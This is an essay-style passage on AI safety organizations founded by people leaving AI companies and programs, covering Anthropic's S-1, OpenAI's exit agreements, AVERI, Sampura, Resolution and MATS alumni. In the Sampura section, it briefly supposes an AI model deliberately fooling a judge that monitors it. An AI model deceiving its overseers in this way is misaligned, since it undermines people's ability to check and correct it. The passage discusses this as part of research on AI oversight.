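Anthropic is hard to see as a 75 percent public-good company today. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion from the S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The loss is less alarming than it looks because, as *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains, it came from revaluing notes as the share price rose, and the business had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised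 $141 billion before its stock market debut and had made about $800 billion in computing commitments. Investors briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's models both bring in money and serve as subjects for safety research, so the size of the business doesn't settle the argument. The company's plans matter more. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, read the filing as saying that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also concluded that Anthropic won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

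Anthropic has told investors that competition requires it to build self-improving AI, which many people in AI safety consider one of the most dangerous things a company could build. This strongly supports its critics. Its defenders can reply that slowing down alone would only give less careful companies the lead. That may be true, but any of its competitors could say the same, and Anthropic was supposed to change how they behaved.

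The accusation about funders is weaker. In 2021 Anthropic told investors that it would concentrate on research "in the immediate term" and then deploy its systems. In its first certificate of incorporation, quoted by Willison (2026), it committed to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", and later versions changed only the description of how humanity would benefit. A careful investor would have known that the founders meant to build and release advanced AI. Some investors may still have expected a research lab and been surprised by what Anthropic became, especially since the founders had told OpenAI that they would probably focus less on products.

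Money from safety funders was also a tiny part of the $141 billion Anthropic eventually raised. The first two rounds came to $704 million, about half of one percent of the total, and FTX supplied most of the second. But the early money mattered more than its share suggests, because without it Anthropic would have had no Claude to show later investors. The founders' reputation for caring about safety probably helped with recruitment too, and some of the people it attracted might never have worked for an ordinary AI company.

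OpenAI would probably have started the race even without Anthropic. It was already selling access to GPT-3 before the split, and Google had the researchers and chips to compete. In 2022, Anthropic had 40 employees and no public product, so critics would have found it hard to argue that the company was speeding up others much. Today Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace, which makes that criticism far stronger.

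Altman testified in court in May 2026 that becoming a for-profit was the only way for OpenAI to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic's history supports his claim. Its founders left a company whose commercial direction worried at least some of them, and then needed even more investment than OpenAI had when they left.

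Anthropic's founders tried to protect the mission through the company's structure. It is a public benefit corporation, and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose its directors. But Mowshowitz found that the founders would largely keep control through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together could overrule the trust. The trust would take over once enough founders had left. He also thought the structure looked designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

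For now, much depends on the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president, the jobs they had in 2021. Founder control protects Anthropic from shareholders who care only about profit, but it also requires employees and the public to trust the Amodeis and their co-founders, much as the Amodeis once had to trust Altman.

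So far the evidence supports Anthropic's defenders on research and early safety commitments, and its critics on whether the company sped up AI development. The benefits could still outweigh the harm if careful people at a leading company find a way to control very capable AI in time. But if the world needed several more years to find one, a scaling policy and some good research would do little to make up for the lost time.

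The split also left the two companies on bad terms, despite hopes in December 2020 for a good relationship. Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies in messages to colleagues. This hostility would make it even harder for the companies to agree to slow down or share safety information, which is already difficult for competitors.

### Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI's other founders

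Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he helped to fire Altman. The next month he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. SSI aimed to build a safe AI system far more capable than people, and planned to sell nothing until it had done so. Sutskever testified that he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Asked about SSI's purpose, he said only that it would do a new kind of research.

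SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees. In April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, though it still had no product. Anthropic's first round had been about an eighth the size of SSI's $1 billion round, even though Anthropic started with about as many people and a record of building GPT-3 together. AI had become far more fashionable by 2024, and Gross knew many investors. Even so, investors had almost nothing to judge except Sutskever's reputation as one of the scientists behind modern AI and a co-founder of OpenAI.

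SSI attracted conventional venture capital firms through its founders' reputations, whereas much of Anthropic's first money came from people close to AI safety. SSI therefore relied less on safety funders' trust. Its plan also avoided the pressure to release a new product every few months. But a company that releases nothing has little chance to set an example, and outsiders can't easily check whether its research is safe. SSI also depended heavily on a few people. Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

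Sutskever's break with OpenAI was less complete than the Amodeis'. In October 2025 he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which he said had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

Paul Christiano also left OpenAI around the time of the Anthropic split, but he founded the tiny Alignment Research Center, where Barnes, also from OpenAI, built the team that became METR. Economists often explain spin-offs as the result of disagreements about which ideas are worth pursuing, and OpenAI had many such disagreements. It had hired people who agreed that AGI might be dangerous but disagreed about what to do. Christiano wanted to work on theory, Barnes wanted to test models, and the Amodeis and Sutskever wanted to build them under their own control.

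## AVERI and Sampura Research: leaving AI companies for nonprofits

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 because he thought he could influence AI companies better from outside. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants independent auditors to check the companies that train the most capable models. Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026 and founded Sampura Research with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. Neither organization began with a team or an ongoing project from its parent, so the founders' reputations and their contracts with their old employers mattered a great deal.

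### Fifteen months between OpenAI and AVERI

Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI. He led its policy research and then advised its executives and board on "AGI readiness", meaning how well OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. He explained why he left in a post, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it published, that he could not write about all the subjects he cared about. He had helped draft several versions of its publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but he had come to find them too restrictive. He also wanted to be less biased, and he had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what he thought they should do.

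The post was friendly to OpenAI. Brundage recommended it as a place to work and thanked Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, for comments on earlier versions. Someone who shows a draft to the executives he is leaving will probably treat them fairly but may drop his harshest points. Brundage did write that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI.

OpenAI broke up his team when he left. The team's economists went to work for the company's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams.

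Brundage had no organization to go to and had never started one. He was open to founding a nonprofit, joining one, or running a "semi-autonomous" project inside one, much as Beth Barnes had done at the Alignment Research Center. He asked readers who knew about fundraising and management to get in touch. His list of research interests had six broad headings, including the economic effects of AI and the control of computing power, and he expected to narrow it after exploring for some months. One item on the list was how a company can show that its AI is safe without revealing valuable or dangerous secrets, and AVERI works on a version of that question.

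AVERI wanted $13 million to pay for two years' work by a staff of 14, and it had $7.5 million of that by its launch, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). The full budget comes to about $464,000 per employee per year. That is a lot for a think tank, but the people AVERI needs could earn more at the companies it writes about.

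AVERI also had a long paper ready, in which Brundage and more than 30 other researchers propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At Level 1, outsiders test a model with limited access, which is roughly what AI companies allow now. Level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty, under which countries would have to trust test results about one another's systems. In *Making third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal*, AVERI describes auditors who look beyond the model, using non-public information to verify a company's safety claims and examine its practices.

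AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself. "We're a think tank," Brundage told Kahn, and he expected accounting firms, testing firms or startups to do the audits. METR took a similar position in 2024, saying its priority was good methods, but many people still mistook it for an official auditor. AVERI may have the same trouble, since TBPN Digest's headline *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) could easily lead a reader to think it conducts audits.

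### An OpenAI insider on auditing

Brundage's years at OpenAI are useful experience for someone designing audits. His teams started the company's external red-teaming program, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, and led the work on its first system cards, the reports that describe a new model's risks. Barnes told Filan that OpenAI invited Barnes's team to test GPT-4 through the red-teaming program. Brundage says that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts, and he helped run one such voluntary arrangement at OpenAI.

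Brundage's history also gives skeptics reasons for doubt. He helped build the voluntary system that he now considers inadequate, and he still has friends and former colleagues at OpenAI. In his farewell post, he predicted that some people would find him too sympathetic to industry. His experience should carry a lot of weight when he explains how an audit could work, but less if he ever has to judge whether OpenAI deserves to pass one. He is less likely to have to make that judgment because AVERI has decided not to audit anyone.

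When Brundage left, OpenAI offered his next project funding, early access to models and free credits for using them, and promised not to review his publications in advance. He had not yet decided whether to accept, because the support might reduce his independence or appear to. According to TBPN Digest, AVERI takes credits from the leading AI developers but no cash.

AVERI does accept donations from current and former non-executive employees of those developers, while METR refuses gifts from current employees. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is a better reason to listen to them than to take their money, since many own shares that could lose value after a bad audit. This conflict of interest poses less risk for AVERI than it would for METR because AVERI doesn't publish findings about particular models.

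Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and writes its own safety standards. Brundage expects insurers to be among the first to demand audits, along with investors and large customers. Insurers have an incentive to find out which AI systems are dangerous, but it only partly matches the public's. An insurer can lose no more than everything it has, so a disaster that kills a million people may cost it the same as a much smaller one that bankrupts it. Private demand for audits would therefore probably do more to prevent ordinary failures than to prevent the catastrophes that most worry people in AI safety.

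### How a small grant request became Sampura Research

Jain worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, before he joined the company's AI safety team in 2023. There he studied how people and AI systems could work together to oversee other AI systems. In 2024 he and his colleagues reported that teams of humans and AI found problems better than AI alone, but only by a fairly small margin. Some of his colleagues lost interest. Jain thought they had only begun to explore the idea, so he left the team and continued the research in his spare time, paying for some of the computing himself.

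His profile on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, listed a $30,000 donation for his work and still described him as an engineer at Google DeepMind.

Jain first planned to work as an independent researcher after DeepMind and mentor newcomers. He asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover his research expenses. Jake Mendel, a program officer there, said "we encouraged him to come back with a more ambitious proposal." Jain and Jacob received $6.5 million and a pledge of $4.2 million more for about 18 months of work. They rounded the total to $11 million in their launch post, *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*.

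The funder chose Jain's proposal and also made it bigger. A small grant would have paid for one person's experiments, but with more than $10 million, Jain had to hire researchers, find a co-founder to share the management, and set up an organization that might outlast his interest in the subject. Coefficient Giving pointed out that few experienced researchers work independently on AI safety. When one of them leaves a company, a funder with plenty of money can get more out of the departure by expanding the plan.

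This approach has risks. Jain's record shows that he is a capable researcher, but it is weaker evidence that he can run an organization. Some of his colleagues at DeepMind, who had seen the results up close, thought further work on the idea would yield little. Their doubts aren't decisive, because a research team inside a company has many other projects competing for its time. But in funding Sampura, Coefficient Giving went against the judgment of people who knew the work well. Sampura also depends on that funding to survive, so Jain and Jacob may find it hard to ignore Coefficient Giving's advice when the first grant runs out.

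Jain also disagreed with DeepMind politically. He took part in a union drive and joined employees who warned against military uses of AI. But Jacob has said that Sampura is less concerned with particular harms than with preparing to oversee much more capable models, so its program comes mainly from the research dispute.

### Doubts about human judges

Sampura will spend its first six months on what it calls judges. A judge is a person, an AI system or a combination of the two that decides whether another AI has behaved correctly and as intended. Sampura plans a leaderboard that compares combined judges with AI systems and people working alone. It hopes AI companies will later use the best judges to train and monitor their models.

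In one possible design, the AI judge settles the clear cases and a person decides the rest. The benefit might be small. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, the AI judge is confident about 900 and gets 855 of them right, and it is unsure about the other 100 and gets 50 right, for a total of 905. If a person decides the unsure cases instead and gets 70 right, the total rises to 925, a gain of 2 percentage points. The person never sees the 45 cases in which the AI judge was confident but wrong, and those may include the ones where a model deliberately fooled it.

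Sampura's founders also argue that people make different mistakes from AI systems, so human review would help with those cases. If an AI judge misses 5 percent of bad behavior and a person misses 20 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 percent. But a person would have to check everything to get that benefit, which is slow and expensive. Their mistakes may also be related, since a lie that fools an AI judge might fool a tired reviewer too.

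A commenter on the launch post raised several other problems. Sampura needs correct answers to score judges against, but reasonable people disagree about some subjects on its list, such as cultural bias and dependence on AI companions. If researchers keep improving a judge against a fixed set of answers, it may learn to do well on that set and still miss what they care about. Sampura also wants to advance safety more than capabilities, yet it wants its methods to work on data used to improve capabilities. A company could use a better judge of computer code to train a model that writes better code.

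Sarah Myers West, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, objected to relying on general benchmarks. She wants tests designed for the ways people actually use AI. She noted that nobody approves a drug as safe in general, only for a certain illness, dose and type of patient.

The most serious doubt is whether people will have much to add for long. Some studies already suggest that AI is better than humans at finding weaknesses in models, and Jain and Jacob accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI. Even then, a good leaderboard would be useful because it could show which tasks still need a person and when they no longer do. This makes the commenter's objection about correct answers more important, since a leaderboard with unreliable answers couldn't show these things.

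### What a former employer can still restrict

A researcher who leaves an AI company usually remains bound by a confidentiality agreement. Jain, for example, can build on DeepMind's published work but normally couldn't use its unpublished results or describe its private systems. Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the latest AI when he left OpenAI, though he thought the public evidence was enough to make his case.

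A non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism, even when it is based on public facts, so it is a particular problem for people who go on to evaluate AI companies or advise governments about them.

Some contracts also limit where people can work or whom they can hire. Non-compete agreements are mostly unenforceable in California, but English courts may enforce one that is reasonable in length and scope. That could affect people who leave an AI company's London office, although a research nonprofit is less obviously a competitor than another AI company. A non-solicitation clause, which bars people from recruiting their old colleagues, can hurt a nonprofit more, because founders often want their first hires to be the colleagues they trust most.

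Shares can tie former employees financially to a company for years. Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange and usually have to wait until the company arranges a sale. OpenAI warns that unauthorized deals violate its transfer restrictions and may make the shares void. A former employee who wants to get rid of a conflict of interest may therefore have no permitted way to do it.

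### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been using these shares to keep former employees quiet. Its exit agreement banned them from ever criticizing the company and from admitting that the agreement existed, according to an extract from her article that Willison published. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

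When they joined, employees agreed to sign a general release, giving up legal claims against OpenAI, within sixty days of leaving. They learned only when they were leaving that the release came with a ban on criticizing the company. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back shares people had already earned was "egregious and unusual", as Business Insider reported.

Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. But Vox then obtained company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' shares. A separation letter signed by Kwon plainly stated the sixty-day rule, according to the copy of Vox's second report posted by North County Cruisers. The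 signatures don't prove that Altman knew, since an executive can sign a document without reading it closely, but they make it hard to blame the policy on junior staff.

On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any earned shares and would not cancel any. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release people from existing ones unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize them, NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported. It also said it would not enforce non-solicitation clauses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the non-disparagement release as covering a majority of past employees. Brundage left five months later, so he should not have faced the old terms if OpenAI kept its promises.

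More than 500 people may have signed the agreement, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post written soon after the news broke. The post listed former employees who might be bound, some of whom had since taken important jobs in AI safety, including Paul Christiano, then at the US AI Safety Institute, and the chief technology officer of its British counterpart. It questioned how people could evaluate OpenAI if they had promised never to criticize it. It also asked former employees who were free to speak to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable.

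The post interpreted one clause as forbidding anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thought this was too broad and that the clause only barred former employees from taking away OpenAI's business relationships. On his reading, the agreement was less of a threat to someone writing AI regulations, but the ban on disparaging OpenAI was a problem either way.

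The secrecy clause also made it hard to find out who had been bound. One former employee wanted to announce that OpenAI had released them from the ban, but had to ask OpenAI for permission first because they were still forbidden to mention that the ban had existed. Others who were less persistent may have said nothing.

OpenAI's changes left ordinary confidentiality in place. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn the public. Their complaints included few specifics, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the agreements they had signed were one reason.

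### Beth Barnes's agreement and shares

By her own account, Barnes made a legally binding pledge in September 2021, while she still worked at OpenAI, to give 80 percent of any OpenAI shares to charity. She made it through Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs donate. OpenAI would not let her donate the shares or give them to a colleague, so the pledge could produce money only after a sale.

She signed the secret release when she left for the Alignment Research Center in the summer of 2022. She asked the OpenAI employee handling her exit what it meant and understood that she could still make true and reasonable criticisms. She told Filan that this was "not how you're supposed to get legal advice".

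Barnes sold all her shares in 2023 to reduce any conflict of interest with METR's work. She had therefore led that work for at least several months while owning part of a company whose models her team was testing. She may still have owned them when it tested GPT-4 early that year.

The pledge reduced this conflict, but only the sale of her shares ended it. If the shares had been worth $1 million, she would have kept $200,000 and charity would have received $800,000. If a damaging report had then halved the share price, she would have lost $100,000 instead of $500,000, but charities she presumably cared about would have lost $400,000.

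In 2024 OpenAI emailed Barnes that it would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, but not from the rest of the agreement. She was unsure whether the email had legal force, because the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Her lawyers had told her the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable anyway.

Barnes did not think fear of losing money had affected her decisions. She said the agreement probably had some effect because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. But she thought other pressures discouraged criticism more. Most of what she knew about OpenAI was confidential, so the agreement restricted her further only when she wanted to comment on public facts. Companies could also punish critics informally, for example by collaborating with them less or making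 life harder for their colleagues. She also wanted METR to be a neutral expert, and compared its role to measuring the air in a chicken barn rather than writing angry letters about the farm.

Her account is believable, partly because she volunteered details that don't flatter her. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and she had reason to defend METR's independence. If she is right about the informal pressures, OpenAI's 2024 reforms solved the smaller part of the problem.

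### Geoffrey Irving and Resolution

Geoffrey Irving avoided OpenAI's exit agreement because he left before any of his shares vested. He later worked at DeepMind and agreed to a non-solicitation clause with its owner, Alphabet. He called that clause "way more normal" because it had a time limit. He then joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and became its chief scientist.

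In May 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit to work on alignment. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the technical work he cared about was best done inside AI companies, which have the strongest models. "This was a bad take!" he wrote. Some experiments need a company's resources, but he had come to think that the companies' safety teams were all pursuing a fairly narrow set of ideas.

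The new organization launched the next month as Sequent. Anthropic's Jack Clark covered it in his newsletter, *Import AI 461* (2026). Two weeks after the launch, Irving renamed it Resolution because a friend's startup was already using the name Sequent, as he explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

Resolution combines members of the British institute's alignment team with researchers from Timaeus. Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, it wants to find reasons to expect that the AI will be safe. It plans to look for them using mathematical theory and experiments, with AI doing much of the work. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders said they had not joined an AI company because they wanted to avoid being drawn into the same research as everyone else. They also thought they might find alignment too hard to solve in time, in which case "it is easier to be loud from the outside."

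They hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving soon awarded them a grant of up to $160 million. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The guaranteed part alone is about ten times Sampura's total funding, including the pledge.

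Irving had a longer record than Jain. He had helped develop the main technique companies use to train models from human feedback, and he had led teams at DeepMind and in government. He also brought colleagues who had worked together, whereas Jain had only one co-founder at the start. Six weeks is still very fast for a grant of this size, so Coefficient Giving probably relied heavily on what it already knew about the founders.

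Resolution is hiring and pays well above usual nonprofit rates, though it can't match the shares AI companies offer. Its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and that they don't plan to train people who need a lot of supervision. They have set aside part of the grant to support researchers elsewhere. The British institute has lost its chief scientist and several alignment researchers, although Irving still advises it and is encouraging people to apply for his old job.

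## Timaeus and the MATS fellowship: founding from a research cohort

Jesse Hoogland entered the MATS fellowship in late 2022 with a master's degree in theoretical physics and some experience starting a health-technology company. About a year later, he and three others launched Timaeus. They had a research agenda, and Hoogland had a mentor from MATS who was willing to help fund it. None of the four came from an AI company, and no parent organization had housed their project.

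### How MATS works

MATS is also a spin-out. It started in late 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Ryan Kidd, a co-founder who now runs MATS, had done alignment research for the initiative. In his old forum profile, *Ryan Kidd*, he still calls the program SERI MATS, after the initiative's initials. MATS is now an independent 501(c)(3) charity with offices in Berkeley and London, and 631 researchers have taken part.

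The main program lasts 12 weeks. Each fellow works on a research project under a mentor and receives $1,250 a week, housing or help paying for it, meals, and $2,000 a week for computing. A research manager helps the fellow choose a manageable project and make progress on it. The mentors come from AI companies, nonprofits and government. They volunteer their time and decide which applicants they want, so Kidd regards them, rather than the fellows, as MATS's main clients.

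Most fellows then continue into an extension, which now lasts 6 to 12 months. In 2024 it lasted four months, and participants had to find their own funding, usually from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to researchers. They also needed a mentor's endorsement and a research plan that outside reviewers liked. According to MATS, 36 of 50 applicants were accepted. Those 36 had each written a plan and persuaded a funder to pay for it, which is useful practice for a future founder.

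MATS now has a track for people who want to start organizations, with founders and chief executives as mentors. One mentor is Alex Holness-Tofts, a co-founder of Resolution, according to his MATS profile (*Alex Holness-Tofts*).

### Why a fellowship produces founders

Fellows share an office for three months, so they can see who finishes things and how people behave when an experiment fails. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, largely because future colleagues could get to know one another's work before committing to anything. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni, 63 percent of respondents said they had met a research collaborator through the program, and 82 percent called their peers the most valuable part of it or a significant part of its value.

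A mentor's word also helps with funders and employers. In a 2025 survey, alumni most often credited MATS with improving their research skills (32), but 30 credited it with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor, according to an analysis by MATS. Much of what fellows gain is therefore evidence that other people can use to judge them.

Fellows also have time to develop an idea before they need an organization to pursue it. If the idea fails after three months, they can take a job elsewhere without laying off employees or disappointing donors. Someone who founds a nonprofit before finding a research agenda has a stronger reason to keep going with a bad one.

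Founding an organization is still unusual, even among MATS participants. The program knew of only one person in its 2024 extension who had co-founded a new safety organization, Decode Research. Most participants wanted to join an existing organization, and a few who had thought about starting their own worried about finding steady funding and competing with richer groups.

### From a conference to an organization

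Hoogland's mentor was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who now works at Anthropic. During the fellowship and its extension, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems change as they train. He then helped organize a conference on alignment and singular learning theory in Berkeley in June and July 2023. Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, which is a mathematical account of how models learn.

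Many different settings of a neural network's internal numbers, or parameters, produce the same behavior, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how complex the network's solution is. Singular learning theory instead measures complexity with the learning coefficient, which is lower when the parameters can vary more without making the predictions worse.

The theory describes an idealized learner that weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires. This learner prefers the type of solution with the lowest value of roughly *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error per example and *λ* is the learning coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.45 and a coefficient of 30. After 100 examples, the value is about 96 for the simple solution and 183 for the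 complex one, so the learner prefers the simple one. After 10,000 examples, the values are about 5,092 and 4,776, so it prefers the complex one.

Such a sudden switch is called a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to find these transitions in real networks and learn what formed during each one. They called this developmental interpretability. If it worked, a company might notice a dangerous ability or goal as it formed, instead of testing for it afterwards.

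On its website, MATS credits two conferences with producing this agenda, one in Berkeley that started in June 2023 and one in Oxford in November 2023. The founders began planning Timaeus in June and announced it on October 22, according to *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023). Timaeus launched with the agenda before the Oxford conference, so the Berkeley conference must have mattered more.

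The announcement mentions MATS only in Hoogland's biography. Daniel Murfet, the research director, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and already an expert on singular learning theory. Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and finances, had the same University of Amsterdam degree as Hoogland and had been chief technology officer of a trading firm. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London, handled strategy and outreach. MATS seems to have supplied Timaeus's executive director, Hoogland, and brought him into the field, while most of the mathematical expertise came from a university.

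Four people, including Hubinger and Kidd, led the first funding for Timaeus, a $142,000 grant through Manifund. Hubinger also became an adviser to Timaeus. He had supervised Hoogland and could judge him far better than a stranger could, but the project had grown out of his own mentoring. Kidd had a milder conflict, because a successful new organization would make MATS look good. This was a reasonable way to make a quick decision about $142,000, but I would want more independent reviewers for a grant of several million.

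Ashgro acted as Timaeus's fiscal sponsor. The team worked mostly online and met at workshops. It hired its first research assistants. It said it could use another $500,000 and, if the research went well, hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024.

### Timaeus outgrows itself

The founders acknowledged the main weakness of their plan. Researchers knew that phase transitions occurred in neural networks, but not how common they were or whether they would be useful for alignment. In its first progress report, Timaeus added that it had been unclear whether anyone could estimate the theory's main quantities in large enough models. By the end of 2024, the team had applied its methods to models with billions of parameters, according to Murfet's forum page, *Daniel Murfet*. That removed a serious doubt about scale, but methods that describe how a large model trains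 may still be far from able to make one safe.

In January 2026, more than two years after its launch, Timaeus was hiring again and had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. It advertised for contractors rather than regular employees, at $50 to $100 an hour, with a premium of about 30 percent to make up for the lack of health insurance and paid leave.

That June, Timaeus's leaders joined Geoffrey Irving and other researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found Resolution. Hoogland, Murfet and van Wingerden were on the founding team, and more Timaeus researchers joined later. This was close to a merger, although MATS's website still lists Hoogland as executive director of Timaeus.

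*Resolution (fka Sequent)* argues that small nonprofits working on alignment theory have not yet changed how companies build their most advanced models. The founders' plan to automate research requires engineers, a lot of computing power and enough security for companies to share unreleased models. They also thought the two teams' ideas fitted together: Timaeus's work might show when to intervene during training but not what behavior to aim for, which Irving's group was working on.

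Coefficient Giving's guaranteed $108 million for Resolution is about 760 times Timaeus's first grant. Timaeus contributed a tested research program and Murfet's scientific reputation, but its founders probably wouldn't have received so much without Irving. A fellowship can lead quickly to a first grant, but in this case reaching the largest sums took almost three more years and a partner with a long record at AI companies and in government.

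### Simplex and Leap Laboratories

Simplex followed a similar path with a different theory. Paul Riechers, a physicist and former MATS fellow who later became a mentor there, founded it with Adam Shai, a neuroscientist from Stanford. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Filan (2024) interviewed them about computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how to predict random processes. They had used it to predict the geometric patterns, including fractals, that a language model's internal activity should form, and then found those patterns in small models.

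Riechers turned down a tenure-track post to work on Simplex. When Simplex made its early appeal for funding on Manifund, its two founders had no staff and wanted to hire two scientists and two engineers for a year. Simplex had a seed donation from one safety fund and $30,000 in commitments through another, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The founders wrote that "just being two people" limited their progress.

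Mahalingam (2025) reported in *Understanding intelligence* that by August 2025 Simplex had a grant from the Astera Institute, a private research organization. Astera has since described Simplex as "a research team at Astera Institute" in a job advert, *Research Scientist*, which puts Astera's endowment at more than $3 billion. Simplex thus solved its funding problem by finding a parent organization after it had started. It now depends on one institution, but its founders can spend less time fundraising and more on research. Resolution's founders wrote in 2026 that Simplex was scaling up.

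Leap Laboratories took the commercial route. Jessica Rumbelow was in MATS's autumn 2022 cohort, where she and another fellow, Matthew Watkins, found strings of text that made language models behave strangely, a discovery that got press coverage. She then won a seed grant to start an organization that would build tools for interpretability, or finding out what happens inside an AI model, and sell them to fund long-term research (ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*). Open Philanthropy added $230,000, mainly because an outside technical adviser recommended it (Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs interpretability research*).

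At its launch, Leap Labs wanted to put a safety-focused interpretability system into the development process of every leading AI company. It later raised venture capital and turned to scientific discovery, starting with agricultural biology and materials science, according to a company profile from The AI Conference. Rumbelow's method is used to find what a model has learned from data, so it may be as useful to a seed company as to a safety researcher, and the seed company is more likely to pay. The change may please investors, but the charitable funders who paid for AI safety got less of what they wanted.

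MATS calls Leap "a spin out of MATS" and now employs Leap's former chief scientist as a research manager. Founders mostly bring MATS reputation and, when they return as mentors or staff, help with the next cohort.

### How many founders there are

In autumn 2025 MATS advertised that 10 percent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups, and that 80 percent were working in the field. MATS didn't say how many alumni there were, but other figures put the 10 percent at between 21 and 35 people. The low estimate uses the 213 people supported by the first five programs, according to a 2024 conference page copied on Longterm Wiki, and leaves out a sixth program that ran in summer 2024. The high estimate comes from subtracting the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 program from the 446 MATS had counted by the end of that year. The remaining 348 still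 include a winter cohort that finished in 2025.

There are probably fewer organizations than founders, since two alumni may start one together. If each organization had two alumni founders, there would be 11 to 17 organizations. MATS names ten in its adverts and reports: Apollo Research, Atla AI, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Theorem, Workshop Labs, Simplex, Cadenza Labs, PRISM Eval and Decode Research. I guess that the full number was between 15 and 20, which is impressive for a program that was about three years old.

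A few months later, MATS repeated both percentages in an advert for its summer 2026 program, but applied them to all alumni, without the 2025 cutoff. Ten percent of 446 would be about 45 founders. That is probably too many, because many of the 446 had only just finished the fellowship, and Kidd has said that new organizations typically take 6 to 18 months to appear afterward.

The description "active AI safety start-up" also fits some of these organizations only loosely now. Timaeus's leaders have joined Resolution, Simplex is part of Astera, and Leap works on crops and materials. Only Leap's change looks like a loss for AI safety, but a funder counting the independent safety organizations MATS has produced should check each one's current status.

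The 80 percent figure, which MATS's website now puts at 75 percent, covers people in quite different positions. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent of respondents were doing alignment work, including 29 percent who were doing research independently, often on short grants. Only 46 percent of alumni answered. If everyone who didn't answer had left the field, the true share would have been 36 percent, and if half of them had left, 63 percent. The true share is probably well above 36 percent, but the survey can't show by how much.

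### What selection hides

Even an exact count of founders wouldn't show how many organizations exist because of MATS. The program looks for talented people who already want to work on AI safety, and some of them would have founded something anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that determined might have found another way into the field without MATS.

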